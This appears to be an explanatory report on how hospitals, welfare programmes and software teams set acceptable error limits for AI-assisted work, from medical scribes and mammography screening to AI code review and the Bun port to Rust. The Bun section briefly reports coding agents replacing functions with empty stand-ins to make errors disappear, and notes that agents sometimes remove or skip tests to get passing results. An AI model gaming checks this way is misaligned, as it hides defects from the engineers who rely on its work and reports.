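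Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that if the new rules had applied to fiscal 2023 rates, chance alone could have decided whether California paid nothing or more than $2 billion. An older set of SNAP penalties, still in force, allows for this uncertainty by applying only when the lower end of a state's confidence interval is more than 5% above the national rate for two years in a row.

### Choosing a yardstick

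Perhaps the most intuitive standard is that AI-assisted work should contain no more errors than the work people did without AI. Applying it requires a measured human error rate. But the pattern of harm can differ even when the average error rate is the same. Ten clinicians who misread different abbreviations each affect some of their own patients, while a model that misreads one abbreviation may affect every patient whose record contains it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that people may also struggle to contest a computer's decision, which could justify a higher standard for AI than for people.

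A defender of parity could reply that the organization should compare each serious type of error and each group of patients separately. This answers much of the objection, but every comparison needs its own large sample. Demanding more than parity can also leave patients with worse notes, if the organization rejects a tool whose notes have fewer errors than ordinary ones but miss the stricter target.

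Fixed percentages are easier to enforce, and some software teams use a version called an error budget. But people can lower the measured error rate without improving the work. Bauer and Schanzenbach point out that the SNAP rate does not count eligible applicants whom the state wrongly turns away. A state could therefore lower its rate by making it harder for households with complicated incomes to enrol. *How Fixing SNAP's Payment Error Rate Formula Would Change State Cost Shares* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that even among the errors it does count, the formula treats overpayments and underpayments unequally, and that correcting this would raise states' rates.

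AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* argues that many errors are correctable mistakes by applicants or officials, and that states now have a financial incentive to reduce them. That is a good argument for keeping an error threshold, but not one that ignores wrongful refusals and sampling error. Congress could count wrongful refusals and bill states only when there is strong evidence of a high error rate.

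Cost-benefit analysis sets the limit at the point where further checking would cost more than it saves, rather than at an arbitrary percentage. The most serious objection is moral. Someone has to assign weights to a missed melanoma and an unnecessary appointment in order to compare them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that this assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which many people reject. The best reply is that a limited budget forces the comparison anyway. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 80 hours of checking was the right amount only if an escaped error took about four and a half hours to sort out. A manager who sets that budget without doing the calculation has still acted as if errors took about that long, and nobody can challenge the figure because it was never written down. But this reply does not show that adding up everyone's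 gains and losses is fair to the people who lose.

Some errors seem so serious that an organization may declare they must never happen. A hospital might have zero tolerance for a missing allergy or a tenfold overdose. But no process involving people or AI can guarantee zero errors, and no audit can prove it. Even finding no errors in 2,995 drafts shows only that the error rate is probably below 0.1%. Staff may also hide an error if reporting it means admitting to something that was never supposed to happen.

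Zero tolerance makes more sense as a rule about how to respond to an error. A hospital could suspend the tool after one missing allergy, whatever the average error rate, until someone finds the cause. The list of errors that trigger a suspension has to be short, or the tool will be suspended too often to be useful. For all other errors, the hospital still needs one of the other standards.

### Who bears the errors, and who sets the limit?

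The people harmed by errors rarely decide how many are acceptable. The company and the hospital accept the risk that a medication list is wrong, and the patient may take the wrong pills as a result. Under the AI Act, the developer that wants to sell a system usually decides whether it is accurate enough. NIST recommends gathering feedback from people a system may affect, but the organization still makes the decision.

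In SNAP, Congress sets the error threshold, states pay for exceeding it, and households deal with the incorrect payments. Overpayments came to 9.28% of benefit dollars in fiscal 2025 and underpayments to 1.33%, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*. A state that wants to lower its error rate quickly therefore has much more to gain from finding overpayments than from finding families who received too little.

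That incentive could also lead states to drop households that qualify. *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) discusses the concern that the incentive explains much of the 9.9% fall in the number of households on SNAP between June 2025 and April 2026. The timing alone cannot establish this, because recent changes to the programme also narrowed eligibility. Other residents could lose services too. The head of the National Association of Counties told Marketplace that local governments would have to cut parks, libraries and probably public safety to cover their share of the costs.

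An organization can give affected people more of a say by publishing its limit, reporting errors separately for the people they harm, and including patients or claimants when it sets the acceptance criteria. Those people may not ask for the lowest possible error rate. Chohlas-Wood warns that checking cases before payment could delay benefits, and that false AI flags could lead to burdensome requests for documents. A family that needs groceries this week might prefer a slightly wrong payment today to a correct one in three weeks. The payment error rate includes wrong payments if the discrepancy is large enough, but it does not measure delays.

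## How do hospitals and clinics set the limit?

Published accounts of how hospitals adopt AI scribes seldom include a maximum error rate. A hospital typically runs a pilot, decides that the drafts are good enough, and makes clinicians responsible for reviewing and signing them. The number of errors that remain then depends on how carefully each clinician reads. In Swedish breast cancer screening, by contrast, researchers wrote down the worst results they would accept before they let AI reduce the number of radiologists who read each scan. They then ran a trial with more than 100,000 women.

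### What a pilot tests

The University of California, Davis, piloted an AI scribe in July and August 2024 with 31 volunteer physicians, who used it for 7,545 notes. The health system's AI Oversight Committee helped design a survey about the drafts. It covered omissions, invented content, bias, and real remarks that the AI had misplaced or attributed to the wrong person. Physicians graded any error on the 0-to-5 severity scale described earlier. They took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey.

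Taylor and colleagues report that 94.7% of the 356 drafts that physicians assessed had no potentially serious error. If those drafts were typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts had a potentially serious error. Even with a random sample of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. This sample was not random, and the physicians were early adopters who judged drafts of their own visits. Most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

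The pilot measured errors in drafts, not in signed notes. Physicians who filled in the survey had just looked for errors and could correct any they found. The survey did not measure the errors that remained in the other 7,189 notes after physicians signed them. Taylor and colleagues conclude that careful review is still essential because some drafts contain serious errors. The scribe's safety therefore depends on physician review, which the pilot did not test. Taylor and colleagues also do not name an error rate that would have led the hospital to reject the tool.

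Hawaii Pacific Health ran a similar pilot from December 2024 to February 2025, which Harvey, Morita and colleagues describe in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. Its 79 clinicians produced more than 25,000 notes, which they checked for inaccuracies before filing. They rated 494 notes for quality and gave 86.6% of them one of the top two marks out of five for accuracy. Twelve notes got the lowest mark. The vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days, so anyone checking a note against what the patient had said would have had a month to do it.

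### Who approves a scribe?

In the United States, a hospital's own committee often decides how much AI error to accept. The committee at UMass Memorial Health includes clinicians, IT staff, lawyers, risk managers, ethicists and health equity staff, according to HealthLeaders. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Health systems shift AI governance as use grows* that Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, has built its own tools for monitoring AI when a vendor cannot validate a product on the hospital's data.

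Some practices start using an AI scribe before a committee has reviewed it. Physicians Practice's *9 ways to keep your AI scribe out of trouble* (2026) describes practices where one physician tried a scribe, liked it and told a partner before administrators had finished vetting it.

A committee also needs a standard for judging the evidence. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, suggests one in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. Clinicians compare AI and human summaries without knowing which is which, and should prefer the AI's more than half the time. The threshold is clear, but a clinician could easily prefer a well-organized summary that leaves out an allergy. CHAI recommends reporting correctness, completeness and safety separately, and weighing any time saved against the work of reviewing.

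England has a more detailed procedure. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, last revised in July 2026, tells a hospital to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and complete the safety case and hazard log described in the previous section. The hospital should also obtain the supplier's safety documents and consult its regional NHS body before starting a pilot. A pilot can last up to four months, and the same rules apply to it. Once the scribe is in use, the hospital should audit clinical notes, review incident reports and collect performance data independently of the manufacturer.

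Suppliers on NHS England's registry certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete and does not endorse any of them, so the hospital still has to judge whether a product is accurate enough. The guidance tells hospitals to define their own measures of accuracy. It gives 99.9% as an example target for the share of time the system is available, but has no equivalent figure for the share of notes that are correct. In January 2026, NHS England said it would publish example hazard logs and advice on evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027. The July guidance describes the risk-assessment templates as still in development.

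The clinician's review also affects how the law treats a scribe. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says a scribe is not a medical device if it only summarizes a visit for a clinician to check and correct before saving. A product that saves its own notes without review and then orders tests is a medical device. NHS England updated its guidance to match the same day, although an appendix still suggests that AI summarization would probably make a product a medical device.

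Makers of ordinary scribes therefore do not have to meet the rules for medical devices, though the NHS's safety standards still apply. Much of the protection comes from the person who reads the draft. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter from NHS England and the MHRA to NHS leaders, makes users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. The letter does not specify how long a review should take or what share of errors it should catch.

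### What does the clinician have to check?

Clinicians who are told to review a note must still decide what to change. To see what they change in practice, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some passages falling into more than one group. One clinician changed "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, to 500 mg. The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so these percentages are not error rates, and they leave out any mistakes that clinicians missed.

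In interviews at the same health system, clinicians described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient, or turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* recommends a standard checklist of what clinicians should verify and how. Judging by the edits, the checklist could start with orders, doses, the certainty of each diagnosis, and whose history the note records.

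Without a shared checklist, clinicians may review notes very differently, which could help explain why the average share of words each Davis physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, but they may have read them. About 68% of the drafts in the quality survey raised no concern, so careful physicians could have left far more notes unedited.

Differences between specialties at Davis also show that the amount of editing is a poor measure of errors, because doctors can edit a draft heavily even when it has no faults. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they assessed, but changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 of their notes with editing records. Family doctors changed about 8%, although they found faults in some of their drafts. The ear, nose and throat samples are small, and the two sets of notes may not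 overlap.

The unedited notes could still be a problem. If 14.9% of all 7,545 notes went unedited and physicians left them that way regardless of content, about 60 notes with a potentially serious error would have entered the record unchanged. If physicians read every note and left only the good ones unedited, the number would be close to zero. Records of edits cannot distinguish between these cases.

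Davis plans to watch for changes in the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes as an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. A rise in unedited notes could also mean that the scribe has improved. To find out which, the hospital would have to check signed notes against recordings.

### Where did the saved time go?

In a 2026 *JAMA* study, Rotenstein and colleagues compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five US health systems. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, the scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day, a 10% reduction. Total time in the electronic record fell by 13 minutes. The reductions were larger for clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits, but only 32% did. Because the study did not assign scribes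 at random, other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

Clinicians with scribes spent a little of the time they saved on seeing more patients. They saw an average of half an additional patient a week, which brought in $167 a month. Sixteen minutes a day is 80 minutes over a five-day week. If a visit takes half an hour, the additional visits used about 15 of those 80 minutes.

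There is no clear evidence that clinicians used the time to rest. Clinicians with scribes did not spend significantly less time on records outside working hours. In Hawaii, the share of clinicians who said they did at least eight hours of such work a week fell from 32% to 8%. But in the software's logs, which Harvey and colleagues analyzed only for frequent users, the time fell from 27 minutes a day to 24, which could be chance. Clinicians may have felt more relief than the drop in logged time suggests, since they also reported much less mental effort.

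The saved minutes don't appear to have gone to checking drafts either. Reading and correcting a draft in the record should already count as documentation, so the 16 minutes are what clinicians saved after any checking. Most of the saved time is unaccounted for. It may have gone to conversations with patients, phone calls or breaks, and the researchers hope further studies will find out.

More careful checking could use up the time saved. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day and uses the scribe for all of them, 16 minutes is 48 seconds per note. If each note needed another minute of checking, the clinician would lose time overall.

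Notes can also get longer. In Hawaii, frequent users' notes grew by 7%, to about 6,100 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. Reading that many words takes more than four minutes at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute. These clinicians spent an average of 5.6 minutes per appointment on notes, including writing and editing. Some of the text may come from templates that nobody needs to reread, but clinicians still have little time to compare the draft with a transcript.

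### When editing cancels the saving

An AI-drafted reply that needs a lot of editing may save a doctor no time. Researchers at Dartmouth analyzed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI drafts with what the doctors wrote. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the drug might require a change of diet. The doctor deleted that and asked whether she could be pregnant.

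A simple formula shows when a draft is worth having:

time with a draft = time to read it + (share rewritten × time to write a reply from scratch)

Suppose a reply takes four minutes to write and the draft takes one minute to read. A doctor who rewrites 30% of the draft finishes in 2.2 minutes, but one who rewrites 75% takes the full four. If the draft takes two minutes to read, the doctor saves no time after rewriting half of it. These times are illustrative, but they fit the experience of Tim Burdick, a family doctor who co-authored the study. He suspects that editing 75% of a message can take longer than writing it, and guesses that doctors need to edit less than 30% to benefit substantially.

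The study shows how editing could cancel out the time saved, but not how often this happens, because the researchers have not yet measured how long doctors spend editing. They also found that adapting the AI to the way individual doctors write reduced the amount of editing by 26%.

A busy doctor can also save time by editing a draft less than it needs. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, more than a third of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. A hospital that measured success by how little doctors edited would count those messages as successes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*, AI was drafting nearly 40% of messages at UCI Health, so insufficient editing could affect many patients.

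### A limit set by trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast cancer screening, because the second sometimes sees a cancer that the first missed. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether AI could identify the scans that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists.

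Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the method in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the AI also marked suspicious areas. A radiologist always made the final decision, and only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read a scan alone.

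The cancers in the first 80,000 women, half of whom had AI-supported reading, show why the cut-off was 10. The table leaves out 306 scans that the AI could not score.

| AI risk score | Radiologists per scan | Women screened | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

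A second reading is much more likely to be useful for scans in the bottom row than for those in the top row. In the top row, where scans are low-risk and read once, a radiologist reading 50 scans an hour would find about one cancer every 100 hours. MASAI did not test letting AI clear these scans alone, though a hospital might be tempted to do so.

Lång and colleagues also deliberately showed radiologists the score. People miss more of what they are looking for when they expect it to be rare, as the experiments with blood cells showed. The researchers hoped to use this tendency so that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

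The researchers set two limits in advance. The first was a safety check after 80,000 women. The usual method found about five cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could stop the trial if AI-supported reading found only three. The limit was loose, because a method that found four would have passed while missing a fifth of the cancers that radiologists normally find. AI-supported reading actually found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for the usual method.

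The second and more important limit was on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some of these are cancers that screening missed. The researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI-supported reading than with the usual method. They chose that margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload.

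In the final results, the usual method had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so that 20% margin would allow about 35 additional cases per 100,000 women. In return, radiologists would make about 92,000 fewer readings, saving roughly 1,800 hours at 50 readings an hour. People may disagree about whether that exchange is fair, but the researchers stated the margin before they knew the results.

Radiologists in one breast cancer screening study did not have to accept more error in exchange for speed. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings with AI support and 109,692 without, a reduction of 44.2%. Radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and did not have significantly more false positives. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues)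 reported the final outcomes in January 2026.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly ruled out a 20% increase but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The higher sensitivity is stronger evidence of a benefit. Some of the additional cancers radiologists found were early ones that might never have harmed the patient, although about half of the increase in these early cancers was high-grade.

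The result applies to one AI system and one type of mammography machine in southwest Sweden, with mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time. They are keeping the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test updated software against known outcomes. Those tests would partly solve the problem of audits going out of date, but would not show whether radiologists had become less careful.

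### Why notes have no such limit

Hospitals could compare screening AI with an existing standard because radiologists already knew how many cancers two readers usually found. Few hospitals know how many serious errors their clinicians' notes contained before they adopted AI scribes. Every screening reader also answers the same yes-or-no question, but clinicians disagree about what belongs in a note, which has to satisfy the next doctor, the insurer and perhaps a court.

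Hospitals would also find it harder to reduce checking unnoticed in screening than in note review. Dropping the second radiologist removes a reading that the hospital schedules and counts, so someone has to authorize the change. If a clinician takes one minute to review a note instead of three, the official procedure and the signature stay the same, and the hospital can still say that a clinician reviews every note.

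The biggest obstacle may be the difficulty of finding errors. A missed breast cancer is usually diagnosed later, and researchers can find that diagnosis in medical records. But an allergy left out of a note may never cause harm, or may cause harm years later in another hospital, where nobody connects it with the note. To count such errors, an auditor has to compare each note with a recording of the visit.

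Suppose a hospital wanted to apply MASAI's 20% margin to signed notes, and 2% of notes contained a serious error both with and without a scribe. It would need more than 20,000 notes from each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in the error rate. At 15 minutes per note, the audit would take over 10,000 hours. Ruling out an increase of two percentage points would take only about 770 notes from each group, or less than 400 hours of auditing, but the hospital would have to state in writing that it would accept a doubling of the serious error rate.

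## How do software teams set the limit?

Software teams can let more errors past review than hospitals can, as long as they notice the errors quickly and can undo them. A team that finds a bug in a new release can often restore the previous version within minutes, while a hospital that finds a wrong dose in a signed note cannot be sure who has already acted on it.

### Which mistakes are cheap to undo?

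Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that someone else reviews before it becomes part of the product's code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process at Meta. A colleague reviews the change, automated tests run on it, and engineers release it in stages. They watch for problems and can roll back to the earlier version.

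Releasing in stages reduces the harm from an escaped error. A bug that breaks a service for an hour would affect a million people if all of them had the new version, but only 10,000 if 1% did. In Lijo's example, if staged release cut the time lost to an escaped error from ten hours to one, the break-even error rate would rise from 0.85% to 10%.

Rolling back restores the code but not everything the code has affected. If a faulty change deletes customers' records, the team needs a backup to recover them. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the main data and the recovery data. A security hole can let an attacker copy private data before the team closes it, and the team can't undo that disclosure. A company can refund a double payment, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment.

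Errors that do damage slowly are also hard to repair. A bug that miscalculates a few account balances a day could go unnoticed for weeks, and the team would then have to work out which balances were wrong. Changes that could cause this kind of damage need careful checking, even if the team releases everything else quickly.

### The error budget

Many software teams limit failures with an error budget. The team sets an availability target, such as 99.9%, and the budget is the remaining 0.1%, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) counts requests instead of minutes, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

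| Availability target | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Failures allowed per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 100 |

A Google speaker in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost everything. Reliability gets much more expensive as a service approaches 100%, while users notice less of the improvement.

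Thurgood's sample policy from Google, for a game service, covers failures over the previous four weeks. Releases continue while the service is within its budget. Once failures exceed the budget, the team releases only security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems until the service meets its target again. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget (about eight minutes of complete downtime) also requires a written analysis and at least one top-priority fix. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so a pause should prevent many of them. Google Cloud (2018) nevertheless describes a freeze on new features as a last resort.

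The budget also gives teams a reason to release changes in stages. A release that failed completely would use up 43 minutes of allowed downtime in 43 minutes if every user had it, but in three days if only 1% of users had it. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* recommends staged releases because a team that wastes less of its budget can launch features sooner.

Like the SNAP threshold, an error budget has a consequence attached, but that consequence arrives within weeks instead of years. The budget works only if people accept it in advance. Google's *Implementing SLOs* advises organizations to have everyone with a stake in the product approve the target, and to commit in writing to acting on it. Without that agreement, a manager with a launch date could ignore the budget.

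The budget measures only the failures that the team has chosen to count. If a payment system charges a customer twice and reports success both times, it has used none of its budget. Thurgood's policy partly allows for this by requiring reliability work when the team discovers uncounted failures that would have exceeded the budget, but someone still has to discover them. A security hole may also cause no failed requests.

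An overall budget can also hide failures among rare but important requests. If 5,000 of a million requests are payments, a fifth of the payments could fail without exceeding a budget of 1,000. A separate target for payments would fix this. Even then, the budget would not show whether reviewers were doing their job, because a team may have plenty of budget left thanks to good tests or a month without difficult changes.

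### A team that made review optional

A team at OpenAI chose to do very little human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote every line of code, including the tests. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, and a team of three engineers, which later grew to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

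Engineers on the team may review a pull request but do not have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other AI agents to review it, and revises it until they have no more objections. Few checks can block a merge. If a test fails intermittently, the team often runs it again later instead of holding up the change.

Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce changes much faster than people can examine them. Lopopolo adds that the same approach would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly.

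Human time is scarce, though engineers might have had time for a quick look at every change. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, so spending ten minutes on each would have taken 35 minutes. But the average pull request added more than 600 lines to the product, and spending an hour on each would have taken nearly half the working day.

The team replaced some of this reading with automatic rules, such as limits on file size and on which parts of the program may depend on which others. When an engineer objects to something in the code, the team can turn the objection into a rule that applies to every later change. This uses engineers' attention efficiently, but it only works for problems that someone has already noticed and can describe precisely.

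The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers. These users could expect faults and report them to the people responsible. A bank that copied the policy would accept much more expensive errors.

Lopopolo acknowledges that Codex copied bad patterns already in the code. At first, engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then gave most of that work to agents, and an engineer can review most of the corrections in under a minute. Lopopolo does not know whether code written this way will stay coherent over several years, and warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment. The account has no figures for how many bugs reached users or how long they took to fix, so outsiders cannot check how much work the corrections took.

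### How many warnings should an AI reviewer give?

A team that uses AI to review code has to decide whether it would rather have more false warnings or more missed problems. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. An AI reviewer told to report every suspicion will usually have higher recall and lower precision.

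Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how OpenAI made this choice for its Codex code reviewer, which it also offers to customers. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because engineers stop using a tool that bothers them with false alarms. In their formula, a warning is worth giving if:

chance it is right × cost saved > cost of checking it + chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

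Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of being right at which a warning is worthwhile:

minimum chance = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

For example, suppose an engineer needs five minutes to check a warning, and a false alarm does another ten minutes' worth of damage. If the bug would waste ten hours, the warning is worthwhile when it has at least a 2.5% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only ten minutes, the minimum is 75%. If a typo would waste three minutes, even a correct warning is not worthwhile, because checking it takes longer. A reviewer should therefore report a possible security hole on fairly weak evidence but mention small faults only when they are almost certainly real.

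False alarms can make engineers less willing to act on later warnings. Suppose, as an invented example, that a piece of code has 100 bugs. At one setting, the reviewer finds 80 of them but also raises 320 false alarms, and impatient engineers act on only 40% of the correct warnings, fixing 32 bugs. At a more precise setting, it finds 60 bugs and raises 20 false alarms. If engineers now act on 90% of the correct warnings, they fix 54 bugs. A reviewer that finds fewer bugs could therefore lead to better code, though Trębacz and colleagues do not report how quickly engineers lose patience.

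OpenAI's figures show that engineers act on about half of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change. On pull requests written by people, 53% of comments led to a change. Engineers can ignore a correct warning or make an unnecessary change, so these percentages don't measure precision, the share of comments that are correct. Recall, the share of bugs that the reviewer catches, is harder to establish. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on bugs that someone had already found, so they could not measure how often the reviewer missed unknown bugs.

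They also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Suppose ten of 100 pull requests written by Codex contain a serious bug, and the reviewer comments on 36 of the 100 and finds six of the bugs. As many as four of the other 64 pull requests could still contain a serious bug. The reviewer and the coding agent also use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, although OpenAI has so far found the reviewer similarly effective on code written by Codex and code written by people.

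OpenAI's preference for precision makes sense when an engineer also examines the code, but it is harder to defend when the AI's approval is enough to merge a change, because no later reviewer will find what it missed. Meta's AI reviewer therefore has a more cautious setting for changes that could be merged without human review. Adams and colleagues explain that it can approve a change only if its confidence is at least eight out of ten and it detects no sign of risk. A false alarm then delays the change by sending it to a human reviewer, but does not let a bug through.

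### The Bun port: a million lines to review

Bun is a tool for building and running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude running at once. The finished change added just over a million lines.

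At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read that change. Sumner instead had two AI reviewers examine each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner checked whether the reviewers were catching differences between the old and new code, and also read a lot of the two versions side by side.

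This kind of review focuses on the process that produces the code. At one point, agents made errors disappear by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Fixing each stand-in by hand would have taken much longer and would not have prevented new ones.

Sumner then relied mostly on Bun's existing tests. They made more than a million checks on each of the three platforms for which he gives figures, and because they were written in TypeScript, they worked on both versions of Bun. He merged the port after all the tests had passed and he had confirmed that they were really running. Confirming this was sensible because agents sometimes remove or skip tests to get a passing result, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, which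 also warns that code can pass every test and still be wrong.

Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million new lines that nobody had reviewed. This is a good question, although describing the code as unreviewed goes too far.

Rust itself catches some errors that the tests missed. Many of Bun's old bugs came from mishandling memory, for instance by using it after releasing it. A program with that kind of mistake won't build in Rust unless the mistake is in a section that programmers have marked as "unsafe". Those sections contained about 4% of the new code. But Rust doesn't check whether a translated function still does what the original did, so Sumner depended on the tests and the reviewers for that.

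They missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke afterwards) and says the team has fixed them all. In one case, a step that ran in every version of the Zig program was missing from the release version of the Rust program, though the developers' own version kept working. In another, a temporary number that nobody replaced lowered the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

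Other translation projects show that code can pass its checks and still be defective. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) compared translations from 11 AI systems with the original programs. All 11 had released defective translations, and their own checks had accepted 86 of them. One system had recorded 90 passes on a check that never reached the condition it was supposed to test. These systems translated a different language, so the results do not provide an error rate for Bun. They do show why a team should test its tests, for example by planting errors in the code and counting how many the tests catch.

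Sumner also separated merging the port from releasing it. The team merged it on 14 May and first offered it as a preview, and the stable version followed on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (2026). Between those dates, the port was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting a copy. The team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and tested parts of the program with large amounts of automatically generated input, which led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

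Outside users also did some of the checking. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, tried the preview on problems it had run into with the old version. In one test, the old version's memory use rose past 900 megabytes and kept growing in a longer run, while the new version's peaked at about 118. Prisma launched a public beta on the preview, but cautioned that people still needed to review the translated code in manageable pieces.

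Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a project like Bun's rewrite needs extremely thorough tests and an engineer who knows the code very well. Having a working original to compare the port with also helps. A team building a new product has no such reference, and if AI writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

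### Matching review to possible damage

For everyday changes, some teams base the amount of review on how much damage a change could do. *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes*, a policy published by the software company Camunda, normally requires a second person to review every pull request. It allows AI review alone for low-risk ones, such as documentation corrections, adjustments to internal tools and configuration changes. A person must review anything that affects production or business logic.

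Some changes fit both descriptions, such as a one-line configuration change that could switch off a security setting in production. Camunda's policy does not specify who decides the tier, so the decision may fall to the author, who wants to get the change merged. An honest author can also choose the wrong tier, since someone who misunderstands what a change does will probably misjudge its risk.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (2026) describes how the web hosting company uses an AI model to label every pull request as high or low risk, instead of letting the author decide whether it needs human review. A person must review high-risk changes, which include those to payments, authentication, security, data integrity and infrastructure. A person must also review any pull request that changes 100 or more files, regardless of the model's label. An AI agent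 can approve low-risk changes, such as styling and documentation.

Vercel set stopping rules before the trial. One was to end it if more than 5.1% of changes had to be reversed, a loose limit at three times the normal rate. Vercel reports that none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review were reversed, compared with two of the 513 that people reviewed. Engineers could still ask for a review, and may have done so for the harder changes. Like incident reports, reversal counts leave out errors that nobody has noticed.

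The model failed to label 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes as high-risk. Vercel tuned it to overestimate risk, because an unnecessary review does less harm than a dangerous change that nobody reads. But the model labels a change low-risk if it can't quote evidence of risk from the code, so it could overlook a danger caused by missing code, such as a forgotten permission check.

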